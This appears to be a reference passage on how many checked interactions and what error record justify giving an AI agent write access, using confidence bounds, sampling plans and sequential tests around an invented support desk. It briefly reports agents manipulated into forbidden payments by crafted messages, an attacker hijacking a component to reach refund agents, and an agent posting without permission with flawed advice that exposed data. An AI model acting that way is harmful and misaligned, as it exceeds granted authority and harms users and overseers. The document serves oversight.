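# How many observed interactions and what error records an AI agent needs before it moves from read-only to write access

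## What a read-only trial is and what it has to decide

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to operate other software. It can look up an account, search a log, send an email or change a record, and it chooses each step based on what it has found so far. In a read-only trial, an organisation lets an agent look at real work and report on it, but gives it no means of changing anything. Staff check the reports, log the mistakes, and eventually decide whether the agent may do more.

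Hospitals have for years run similar trials, called silent trials, in which prediction software runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones would need surgery. On images set aside from its original data, it scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On 523 kidneys from new patients, it scored 0.50 and marked every one as obstructed. Most of the drop came from a difference in file format, because the old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team converted the images, the score rose to about 0.85. The bad predictions hadn't affected any child's care because no clinician had seen them.

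Software engineers call this arrangement shadow mode, and medicine now uses the name too. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends it because live work shows the true mix of cases, which old data may not. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation of software that reads chest X-rays. Radiologists never saw the software's output, and the evaluators reviewed it afterwards.

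### A support desk

An online kitchen appliance shop, for example, receives 2,000 support tickets a week. Its agent reads each ticket, assigns a category, writes a short summary and suggests an action, such as a refund or a repair. Each ticket handled this way is one interaction, meaning a complete piece of work that someone can judge right or wrong.

The shop is invented, but real systems do similar work. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes a support assistant for data platforms whose language model labels every ticket with, among other things, a request type, a summary and the final action. In *TickIt* (2025), a language model decides which customer tickets to escalate. People can also check such work. For *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor reviewed 522 cases and answered three yes-or-no questions about each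 summary: whether it covered the customer's issue, captured what the support worker had promised, and was true to the conversation.

A trial is read-only only if the agent's permissions prevent it from making changes. Instructing the agent not to make them is too weak, so if the shop's agent logs in with an account that could issue refunds, the trial is not read-only. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario close to the shop's. A company has an agent triage support tickets and fetch account details. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier and gives the component broad access without much review. An attacker takes over the component and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

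### The steps from reading to writing

Organisations that widen an agent's powers gradually tend to go through something like the following steps.

| Step | What the shop's agent may do | How a mistake reaches a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Process live tickets while nobody uses the output | It cannot |
| Suggestions | Show staff a category, a summary and a proposed action | A member of staff acts on it |
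| Limited writes | Set the category without asking, perhaps send a standard acknowledgement | Directly, though staff can usually put it right |
| Wider writes | Issue refunds, close cases, change accounts | Directly, and sometimes for good |

In the first two rows the agent is read-only. From the third row on it has write access, which is permission to change records, send messages, run commands or make other changes. This reference is about the move from the second row to the third, when the agent first changes something that no person has approved. A promotion is any decision to give an agent more permission.

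*Safe Rollout*, from GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells AI tools to developers, uses slightly different stages: report-only operation, "staged" writes that people preview, and direct writes to the live system. Between the last two it puts an optional step called shadow evaluation, in which the agent writes to a disposable test copy. (In shadow mode as defined here, the agent writes nothing.) GitHub adds this step because a preview can show whether the agent's judgement is sound, but not whether the writing itself works, for example whether the permissions are right or whether two simultaneous changes collide. A read-only trial can't show that either, however many good summaries the agent produces.

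It is hard to say how many agents have reached this stage. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, and found 13 systems with published evaluations. Eight only read, five could propose changes or make them within tight limits, and none ran a full cycle of making changes and checking the results without people. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use. One team's agents write bug reports for engineers to review but can't touch the live system. Another team's agent recommends actions, which an engineer carries out. Of the surveyed agents, 68% take no more than about ten steps before a person intervenes. That percentage is a rough guide, because the survey leaned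 on the researchers' own professional networks and ended in late 2025, but it suggests that plenty of agents stay on the second row by design.

*AI Agents in Action* (2026), which the World Economic Forum wrote with Capgemini, a consultancy that sells AI services, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its authority. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own way to a goal, and authority is its permission to read, write, execute or transact. An agent that takes forty steps to produce one report has a good deal of autonomy but no authority to write. Promotion here always means an increase in authority.

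There is plenty of advice on when to promote an agent, but most of it is vague. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend "continuous evaluation" to decide when to widen an agent's scope and when to reduce it, but they don't specify a number of interactions. The World Economic Forum calls for "promotion gates", with thresholds that each organisation sets for itself. *Shadow to Autopilot* (2026), published on the practitioner's blog tianpan.co, criticises most teams for accepting gradual rollout in principle without having a concrete measure for moving to the next stage. Some organisations have published figures, but it helps to establish first what is being counted.

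### Three errors

The shop's reviewers keep an error record, a log of every interaction they have judged right or wrong, with details of each error. Most of the errors are of three kinds.

A customer writes that her coffee machine leaks and asks what to do. The agent summarizes her message as "Bought in March, receipt attached, under warranty." She gave no date and attached nothing. This is a hallucination, a statement that the source material does not support. It is still a hallucination even if she did buy the machine in March, because the agent had no way of knowing.

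Another customer complains about a late delivery and mentions in the last line that the new kettle smells of burning. The agent files the ticket under "delivery" instead of "product safety", which someone at the shop checks every hour. Putting an item in the wrong category is a misclassification. These are the easiest errors to count, but the count alone can mislead, because a delivery complaint filed under "returns" adds as much to the total as the kettle ticket and wastes only a few seconds of a colleague's time.

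In another thread, eleven messages long, a customer asks for a refund on a blender and then agrees to a replacement. Four days after it arrives, he writes that the new one is cracked and he wants his money back. The agent writes, "Customer asked for a refund, then accepted a replacement, which arrived on Tuesday. Suggest closing the case." Every statement in that summary is true, but it leaves out the last message, which the shop needs to decide what to do. This is a confidently wrong summary, meaning one that is wrong on a point that matters and gives no sign of doubt. A reviewer who checked each sentence against the thread would pass it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes the same point about AI output in general: people catch obvious inventions but miss the errors in mostly correct summaries.

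### Reading does harm through people

An agent's mistakes do less harm when it can only read than when it can also write. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group that works on data systems for agents, illustrates the difference with a tax agent whose mistakes are only wrong answers while it estimates revenue from financial records, but can bring penalties and lawsuits once it files the returns. Wrong answers can still do harm, though, because people usually ask for an answer in order to act on it. In the shop, the person who reads "suggest closing the case" may well close it.

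In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the agent's advice was flawed, and an employee who followed it exposed large amounts of data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, which describes the whole incident as alleged, reports that the exposure lasted nearly two hours. The agent was not strictly read-only, because it also posted its reply without permission, which is a small write, but a person took the step that exposed the data.

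*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, a personal blog post, describes a return to a paused project whose notes listed fourteen code repositories still to convert. A two-minute recount showed that some had since emptied out and that newer ones were missing from the list. The notes had been accurate when written but were now out of date. Agents sent out on the old count would have gone to finished work and left new work undone. The post concludes that a task that only reads can still cause a serious mistake if its report is used to decide what happens next.

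Neither story gives a rate, so we can't tell from them how often wrong summaries lead to wrong actions. They do show that the second row of the table is a different test from the first. In shadow mode nobody can act on a bad summary, so the shop doesn't learn what its staff would do with one. When staff do see the suggestions, their approval is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The World Economic Forum warns that supervisors tire and, under a heavy load, start deferring to the agent. If they do, the number of approved suggestions depends partly on the staff's patience.

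### Two wrong decisions and three quantities

At the end of the trial, the shop can mistakenly promote an agent that is not good enough or hold back one that is. Factories have long faced a similar choice when they inspect a sample from a batch of parts and must accept or reject the whole batch. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual method, which is to count the defective items in a sample and then follow rules to accept the batch, reject it or sample again. In the standard terms, given in a University of Rhode Island course handout, accepting a bad batch is the consumer's risk and rejecting a good one is the producer's risk.

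Keeping an agent read-only for longer than necessary wastes staff time, though this gets little attention. *TickIt* estimates that a human analyst needs about one minute to read a ticket and decide whether to escalate it. At the shop's volume, that adds up to about 33 hours of unnecessary checking a week.

To choose between the two mistakes, the shop first needs a tolerance, which is the highest error rate it will accept for a given kind of action. It might accept one ticket in 50 going to the wrong queue, which at its volume means colleagues forward 40 a week, but it would hardly accept one refund in 50 going to the wrong customer. So the shop needs several tolerances for one agent, and it has to set them based on the harm an error would do and the chance of undoing it, because they can't be derived from statistics.

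It also needs a number of judged interactions, counting only those that staff have checked. If the agent has processed 2,000 tickets and staff have checked 100, the number is 100.

It also needs a confidence level, which is the least intuitive of the three. Suppose the shop tolerates an agent misfiling 2% of tickets, and promotes an agent after 20 judged tickets with no errors. An agent that misfiles 5% of tickets, two and a half times the tolerance, has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of making no mistakes in 20 tickets and being promoted. An agent that misfiles 1%, which is within the tolerance, has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake and being held back. Requiring a longer run with no errors makes it harder for both agents to pass. To reduce both risks, the shop must judge more tickets and allow a few errors among them. That is why the sampling plans in the textbook chapter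 *Attribute Sampling Plans* specify both the sample size and the most defects the sample may contain.

A record rules out an error rate at 95% confidence if an agent with that rate would produce a record at least as good less than one time in twenty. Twenty tickets without an error do not rule out a 5% error rate, because an agent with that rate would produce the same record more than one time in three. The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate the record does not rule out, and a cautious team grants write access only when that bound is below the rate it will tolerate. A team that always follows this rule will grant access to at most about one in twenty of the agents whose error rates exceed its tolerance, but this does not mean it can be 95% sure that a particular agent it approves is within tolerance.

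The comparison with factories breaks down in one place. A factory inspects the same bolts it ships, but the shop inspects the agent's categories, summaries and suggestions while deciding whether to let it issue refunds and close cases. A bound on misfiled tickets applies only to misfiled tickets, at this shop, with this version of the agent. Bilal and colleagues ask what must be true before an agent moves from gathering evidence to proposing or making changes, and a low error count can only be part of the answer. The strength of any error record as grounds for promotion therefore depends on what it rules out and which behaviour it covers.

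## How many interactions a given error limit requires

Twenty tickets without an error are too few to rule out a 5% error rate. The shop needs 59 error-free tickets in a row, which is the shortest run that an agent with a 5% error rate would complete less than one time in twenty.

### A run with no errors

Suppose that the agent gets a share ε of its interactions wrong, and that each interaction is independent of the rest, like a toss of a weighted coin. (Real interactions aren't quite like this, which pushes the numbers up.) Its chance of getting one interaction right is 1 − ε. Its chance of getting two in a row right is (1 − ε)^2, and for N in a row it is (1 − ε)^N. Now let ε be the tolerance, and let δ be the risk the shop accepts of promoting an agent with exactly that error rate, which is 0.05 at 95% confidence. The run is long enough when

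(1 − ε)^N = δ, which gives N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the shop rounds N up. For a tolerance of 5%, N is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the shop needs 59 tickets. An agent whose error rate is above the tolerance is even less likely to complete the run, so a completed run also rules out all higher rates.

The logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for a small ε the logarithm of 1 − ε is close to −ε, so N is about 3/ε. Equivalently, N interactions without an error give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/N on the error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and its classic statement is a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of the article's examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast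 dye that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new dye covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The upper bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old dye, so this record alone doesn't show that the new dye is as safe.

A decade later, some surgeons were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave them the same advice, which was to calculate 3/n before being reassured by a count of zero. They recommend this shortcut for more than 30 cases.

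| Tolerance | Errors this allows the shop per week (2,000 tickets) | Clean run needed at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 100 | 59 | 60 |
| 2% | 40 | 149 | 150 |
| 1% | 20 | 299 | 300 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 598 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2,995 | 3,000 |

Halving the error limit roughly doubles the number of error-free interactions required. *TickIt* estimated that a reviewer needs a minute to decide whether to escalate a ticket. At that rate, review takes about an hour for the 5% limit and about 50 hours for the 0.1% limit, and the reviewer must find no errors in that time. The documentation for `reliability`, a Python library for engineers, gets the same 2,995 for a 0.1% limit on a batch of manufactured parts, and warns that a single failure during the test means the batch has missed the target.

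Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra interactions than lowering the tolerance. At a 5% tolerance, an agent needs 45 consecutive error-free interactions for 90% confidence, 59 for 95% and 90 for 99%. Going from 95% to 99% cuts the risk of promoting an agent that exceeds the tolerance from one in twenty to one in a hundred, and it takes about 50% more interactions. Cutting the tolerance from 5% to 1% takes about five times as many.

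Statistical software may give different figures from these. A help page from the software maker GraphPad, *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, explains why. The usual 95% interval has a lower and an upper limit and leaves a 2.5% chance that the true error rate lies beyond each. When the record contains no errors, the lower limit is zero and can't be wrong, so the upper limit holds at 97.5% confidence. For 59 clean tickets the software would give an upper limit of 6.1%, and the shop would need 72 clean tickets to bring it under 5%. Either convention is fine for a promotion rule, as long as the shop writes down which one it uses.

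### Allowing a few errors

Requiring 59 tickets in a row without an error holds back many good agents. An agent that gets 1% of tickets wrong has only a 55% chance (0.99^59) of passing, so the shop may prefer a longer trial that allows an error or two.

With one error allowed, an agent passes if it makes no errors, which has probability (1 − ε)^N, or exactly one, which has probability N × ε × (1 − ε)^(N − 1). The second formula is multiplied by N because the error could fall on any of the N tickets. The shop needs the smallest N for which the two probabilities sum to at most δ, which is 93 at a 5% tolerance. Each further error allowed adds another term to the sum.

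| Errors allowed | Interactions, 10% tolerance | Interactions, 5% tolerance | Interactions, 1% tolerance | Chance that an agent with a 1% error rate passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 75 | 153 | 773 | 93% |

*Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (Falk and Meeker, 2023) gives the figures for a 10% tolerance. It examines how many valve parts a manufacturer must flex, and for how long, before it can trust the design. The most common requirement is 29 parts with no fracture, which manufacturers often choose because it uses the fewest parts. But if the true fracture rate is 1%, a manufacturer has a 75% chance of passing with that plan and a 92% chance with a plan that tests 46 parts and allows one fracture.

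Nuclear engineers use the series for 5% and 1% slightly differently. They simulate a reactor many times with varied inputs to find a value that at least 95% of all possible results would stay below. The highest result from 59 simulations gives them that value with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 results fall within the lower 95% is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. With 93 runs they can use the second highest. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the options for Idaho National Laboratory. A limit from 59 runs was about 41% above the true value, and a limit from 153 runs was about 21% above it. They recommended 153 runs, which take more work but give a less needlessly strict limit. Similarly, a shop that moves from 59 tickets to 153 reviews more tickets in exchange for a less needlessly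 strict test.

The shop has to choose its row before the trial starts. If it plans for 59 tickets, finds an error and then continues to 93, it has given the agent two chances to pass, and the risk of promoting a bad agent rises above 5%.

Falk and Meeker also recommend straining some parts until they break, because a test that every part survives doesn't show where or how a part would fail. The shop could similarly test the agent on deliberately awkward tickets, such as long threads in which the customer changes their mind in the last message. It should leave those tickets out of the count, since they don't represent the normal mix of work.

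### Agents close to the tolerance

Three errors in 153 tickets is an observed error rate of 2%, and the agent has to do that well for the shop to rule out an error rate of 5%. An agent with a higher observed rate can still pass, but only over a much longer trial. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method for testing software controllers whose inner workings the buyer can't see, calculates how much longer. It also uses a 5% limit, at 90% confidence.

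| Errors observed | Smallest trial that still rules out 5% (90% confidence) | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

Because of chance, the error rate observed over N interactions typically differs from an agent's true rate p by about √(p(1 − p)/N). The shop must therefore judge four times as many tickets to halve that variation. It can reliably tell a 4% agent from a 5% agent only if the variation is well below one percentage point. Telling a 4.5% agent from a 5% agent requires half as much variation, and so roughly four times as many tickets. The number of interactions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the agent's true rate and the tolerance.

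NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives sample sizes for this kind of test by replacing the exact probabilities with the bell-shaped normal curve. For a one-sided test at 95% confidence, in which the agent should have an 80% chance of passing, that approach gives

N ≈ [1.645 × √(ε(1 − ε)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]^2 / (ε − p)^2.

The 1.645 comes from the confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing. With a 5% tolerance, an agent needs about 120 interactions if its true error rate is 1%, 250 at 2%, 630 at 3%, 2,700 at 4% and 11,000 at 4.5%. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance, and a better analysis of the record would not avoid this growth. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves that the inverse square is the best achievable in a closely related problem.

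The law describes how the required number of interactions changes as the agent's error rate approaches a fixed tolerance. If the tolerance and the error rate fall by the same factor, the required number rises only by about that factor, which is why each number in the 1% column of the earlier table is about five times the corresponding number in the 5% column.

With an agent that has a 4% error rate, the shop would spend about 45 hours on review to establish that the agent is slightly better than it has to be. That time would probably be better spent fixing the agent's most common mistake. Reducing the error rate from 4% to 2% would shorten the trial by about 90% and also benefit customers.

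### What ten clean approvals rule out

Many promotion rules use a round number. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) examine a rule that lets an agent act alone after a person has approved ten of its actions in a row. Both work at Pheo Inc, which makes software that decides whether an agent may take an action, so they have a commercial interest in how such rules work. However, their arithmetic uses the standard formula, and anyone can check it.

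After ten clean approvals, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%. An agent that gets a quarter of its actions wrong could still produce that record, so ten trials are too few to distinguish it from one that makes no errors.

The chance that the eleventh action will go wrong is a different figure from the 25.9%. Calculating it requires a prior, which states how likely the shop thought each error rate was before the trial. If the shop thought every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely (a uniform prior), the chance of an error on the next action is 1/12, or 8.3%. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the ten real successes, which gives one failure in twelve actions.

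A uniform prior is hard to defend here because it puts half the probability on error rates above 50%, and hardly anyone would trial an agent they thought that bad. Winkler and colleagues show how much the choice of prior matters in the case of the dye. Someone who expects the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%, would put the next patient's risk at 0.022% after the 167 clean cases. The rule of three gives 1.8% for the same patients, which is about 80 times as high.

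A prior of that kind could shorten a trial considerably, and a team that has already run three versions of an agent does have some evidence about the fourth. But the people who choose the prior are usually the people who want the agent to get write access. When the record is short and free of errors, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so two reasonable priors can lead to opposite decisions. The upper confidence bound needs no prior, which makes it the better basis for granting permission, even if it is too pessimistic as a forecast.

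Using the bound as a forecast can do real harm, as a case from Winkler and colleagues' own circle shows. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had correctly returned about 13,000 negatives and, until then, no positives. The family needed the test's false-alarm rate to judge whether she was ill. The rule of three gave a cautious-looking rate of 3 in 13,000, which put the chance that she had the disorder at under 2%. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, put that chance at about 5%. The rule made illness look less likely because it assumed a high false-alarm rate. The shop could make the same mistake if its agent had never wrongly flagged a product as dangerous and then flagged a kettle. The upper bound on false alarms would understate the chance that the kettle was dangerous, so it would be a poor reason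 to delay dealing with it.

Taneja and Weber propose replacing the flat threshold of ten with a required number of consecutive error-free interactions that depends on the kind of action. They set the error tolerance at 10% for edits to documentation and tests (29 in a row), 5% for ordinary system commands (59), and 2% for changes to business logic (149). Pheo's own product, however, applies one threshold to everything. For 13 kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords, they set the tolerance at zero. Because ln(1 − 0) is zero, the formula then has no finite answer, so the agent never gets to act alone for these actions.

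### Starting again after every error

In Pheo's system a rejected action sets the count back to zero, so an agent needs 59 approvals in a row, however many it has collected before. The shop can work out the average cost one step at a time. Write E(N) for the average number of actions that staff must judge before the agent reaches N in a row. It must first reach N − 1 in a row and then attempt one more. With probability ε that last attempt fails, and the agent is back at the beginning with the whole of E(N) ahead of it. Therefore

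E(N) = E(N − 1) + 1 + ε × E(N), so E(N) = (1 − (1 − ε)^N) / (ε × (1 − ε)^N).

An agent with a 5% error rate needs an average of 392 interactions to get 59 in a row without an error. Taneja and Weber report averages of 202 for a run of 29 at a 10% error rate, 965 for a run of 149 at 2%, and 3,807 for a run of 598 at 0.5%. Each average is six or seven times the length of the run. They think several hundred approvals are feasible for frequent, low-stakes actions if the work is spread over months. For rarer actions, they recommend treating the number as a sign that the organisation shouldn't automate them.

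These averages are for the agent the rule is supposed to stop, one whose error rate is exactly at the tolerance. An agent with a true error rate of 1% needs only about 81 judged actions on average to reach 59 in a row without an error. An agent with a rate of 10%, twice the tolerance, needs about 5,000. If the shop's staff judged every ticket, they would get through 5,000 in two and a half weeks, and that agent would then be promoted on a genuine run of 59. A count that can restart indefinitely only delays a bad agent, so the shop would also have to limit the number of restarts.

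Taneja and Weber mention the alternative of keeping the whole history and letting a rejection lower the agent's standing without erasing it. They prefer the reset partly because an auditor can verify it by counting. The plans that allow a few errors in a fixed number of tickets are just as easy to verify, and under them a bad result on the 59th ticket doesn't erase the 58 good ones before it.

*Acceptance or Rejection of Lots* (2025) takes the formula for runs from the mathematician William Feller and applies it to failures. If 1% of items are defective, three defects in a row turn up about once in a million items, so an inspector who sees three in a row can conclude that the rate is above 1%. A shop could use this to end a trial early and send the agent back after three misfiled tickets in a row, regardless of its overall record, though staff should first check that the three tickets didn't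 share a single cause.

### From an error rate to a number of wrong writes

An error limit is a rate per action, so the harm also depends on how many actions the agent takes. Taneja and Weber give the example of an agent with an error rate of 0.5% that takes 1,000 actions without supervision. On average, 5 of those actions will fail (0.005 × 1,000), and the chance that at least one fails is 99.3% (1 − 0.995^1000). The shop handles 1,000 tickets in half a week, so an agent with a clean run of 598 tickets, which took ten hours to review, could still make an average of ten mistakes a week.

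Suppose the shop wanted a 95% chance of no mistakes in 1,000 actions. The error rate could be no higher than about one in 19,500, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 58,400 consecutive tickets without an error. The shop takes 29 weeks to receive that many tickets, and a person would have to check every one. If a single error would be intolerable, a read-only trial of any practical length can't justify the permission. The shop would have to make the error reversible or have a person approve each action.

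For errors that the shop can tolerate occasionally, it is easier to start with how many it would accept each month and calculate the tolerance from that. If the agent would issue 400 refunds a month and the shop can accept an average of four wrong ones, the tolerance is 1%, for which the table gives 299 refund suggestions in a row without an error. If the shop can accept an average of only one wrong refund a month, the tolerance is 0.25% and the required run is 1,197.

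If an agent will make M writes a month and at most B of them may be wrong, the tolerable error rate is B/M, and the rule of three requires 3M/B checked suggestions in a row without an error. If the trial produces M suggestions a month and staff check them all, it lasts 3/B months, whatever the volume. A limit of four errors a month therefore takes about three weeks to test, one a month takes three months, and one a year takes three years. If staff check only a tenth of the suggestions, each trial takes ten times as long.

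The finance department may mean four mistakes a month as an average or as a maximum, and it helps to ask which before the trial begins. An agent with a 1% error rate on 400 refunds a month will average four mistakes, but by chance it will make more than four in about 37% of months. If four is a maximum, and the department will accept more than four in about one month in twenty, the average has to be about two. That halves the tolerance to 0.5% and doubles the clean run to 598.

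When a budget covers several kinds of error, the shop should count them together. Suppose staff check 299 tickets and find no errors in the category, summary or suggested action. Each kind of error then has an upper bound of 1%, and the three bounds add up to 3%. But since no ticket contained an error of any kind, the upper bound for all three together is also 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several cautious bounds from the rule of three produces a figure more pessimistic than the chosen 5% risk requires.

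A fixed error budget also lowers the tolerable error rate as the volume of work grows. If the agent starts issuing 800 refunds a month, a budget of four wrong refunds allows an error rate of 0.5% instead of 1%, and the 299 clean suggestions that justified write access are no longer enough.

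## Why real interactions count for less than the formula assumes

The formula for a clean run assumes that interactions are independent, that staff notice every error, that they look at the total only once, that the tickets they check resemble the ones the agent will handle later, and that the agent doesn't change. Real trials break these assumptions, usually in ways that make the record look stronger than it is.

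### Errors that come in groups

Suppose the shop's 300 checked tickets come from 30 trade customers who sent ten each. One customer writes long, rambling messages that the agent often misreads. Another sends only an order number and the word "broken", and the agent always gets these tickets right. After staff have checked a few tickets from either customer, they learn little from that customer's other tickets.

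Statisticians describe this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variation that lies between groups, here customers, and not within them. If ρ is 0, two tickets from one customer are no more alike than any other two. If ρ is 1, the agent gets all of a customer's tickets right or all of them wrong. For n interactions in groups of m, the effective sample size is

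n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, the shop's 300 tickets count as about 107 (300 / 2.8). If all 300 were clean, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 2.8% instead of 1%.

Checking more tickets from the same customers hardly helps. However many tickets a customer sends, they count as at most 1/ρ independent tickets. That limit is five here, so 30 customers can't provide the equivalent of more than 150 independent tickets. The extreme case is running the agent on the same ticket repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item of a benchmark ten times, and found that the ten ratings counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

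The effective sample size is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a fuller calculation, the beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own error rate. For the shop's 300 clean tickets, that model gives an upper bound of about 1.8% on the error rate. The approximation overstates the bound in this case, but the record is still much weaker evidence than 300 independent tickets would be.

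Measured clustering varies widely. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on exam questions from 14 subjects. The median ρ was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, that cut the effective sample almost in half. For one pair of models, the effective sample was about a thirtieth of the nominal one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found practically no clustering in a large set of votes on chatbot answers, where hardly any prompt appeared twice.

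The shop therefore can't use someone else's value of ρ, and it will have trouble measuring its own. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites earlier work on medical trials that found pilot studies are usually too small to estimate ρ well, and it warns that the usual corrections are too optimistic when there are few groups. Estimating ρ is hardest after a run with no errors, because staff then can't see whether errors cluster.

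One way to address this is to count groups of interactions instead of single interactions. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 messages that people had written to trick a payment agent in a public competition. The study comes from APort Technologies, which developed the payment check being tested. In the three settings that allowed payments only to approved recipients, 14 models working without the check made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 evaluations. Messages from one competitor's session led to 67 of these payments (47.9%), and messages from 24 of the 790 sessions led to all 140.

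With the check in place, there were no forbidden payments in 69,297 evaluations. Counting each evaluation separately gives an upper bound of 0.0043% on the rate of forbidden payments. Counting the 790 sessions instead gives 0.38%, nearly 90 times as high, and Uchibeke quotes the higher figure. Attackers tend to reuse a trick that works, so errors on the shop's ordinary tickets may be less concentrated, but one faulty batch of kettles can still bring in fifty near-identical tickets in a morning. The shop would do best to check one ticket per customer and spread the checks over several weeks and many products.

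### Promoting on the first good day

If a shop starts with the 59-ticket plan and moves to the next longer plan whenever the agent fails, a bad agent gets extra chances to pass. An agent with a 5% error rate has a 7.5% chance of passing by the second plan (93 tickets) and a 10.6% chance by the fourth (153 tickets).

The observed error rate fluctuates around the true one. A team that checks it every day and promotes the agent on the first good day is more likely to promote an agent that makes too many errors, because it stops when the observed rate happens to be low. If the trial has no end date, an agent whose true error rate is exactly at the tolerance will eventually pass.

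*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated repeated testing of software that controls robots, comparing a new version with the old one after every 100 attempts, up to 1,200. When the new version was no better, a standard test still promoted it in 16.1% of cases, about three times the intended rate. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) examined how a registry should decide whether to admit "skills", which are add-ons for agents. A test applied once let in about 5% of useless skills, but when the registry repeated the test after each new variant, it let in up to 34.5%.

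Some statisticians reply that repeated checking needn't matter. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) sets out the Bayesian argument that what the shop should believe about its agent depends on the shop's prior and the errors it saw, not on why it stopped counting. This is correct, but only if the prior is sound and the agent doesn't change during the trial. The purpose of a promotion rule is also to limit how often the shop would promote an agent with a 5% error rate, and the Bayesian argument doesn't set that limit.

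A shop that wants to check after every ticket can use the classic test from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The shop chooses an acceptable error rate (say 1%) and an unacceptable one (say 5%). Staff then track how many times more likely the agent's record would be at the higher rate than at the lower one. This ratio starts at 1. A correct ticket multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and an error multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. If the shop allows a 5% chance of each wrong decision, it promotes the agent when the ratio falls to 1/19 and sends it back when the ratio reaches 19. In between, it continues the trial.

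If an agent makes no errors, the ratio falls to 1/19 after 72 tickets. Each error takes about 39 more clean tickets to offset. If the agent gets the first two tickets wrong, the ratio rises to 25 and the trial ends.

| Errors so far | Promote at ticket | Send back if the latest error comes by ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 8 |
| 3 | 192 | 48 |
| 4 | 232 | 88 |

The clean run is 13 tickets longer than the 59 in the simple plan, but the shop can check the results at any time and continue after an error. The shop can shorten the run by accepting more risk. Accendo Reliability, a website for engineers, uses the same two error rates with a 10% risk of passing a bad batch, which reduces the run to 55 clean tickets.

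Wald's test needs about 110 tickets on average to reach a decision on an agent with a 1% error rate, while a plan with a fixed number of tickets and the same two risks would need 181. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same risks needs fewer observations on average when the true error rate is one of the two rates chosen for the test. Bhardwaj (2026) applied Wald's test to AI agents in shopping, customer support and programming in *AgentAssay*, and reports 78% fewer trials than with a fixed number.

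The test is less decisive when an agent's true error rate falls between the two rates. If the true rate is around 2.5%, the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the agent has roughly an even chance of promotion. Wald's test also assumes that tickets are independent, so two errors from the same rambling customer could end a trial the agent deserved to pass.

### Requests that rarely come up

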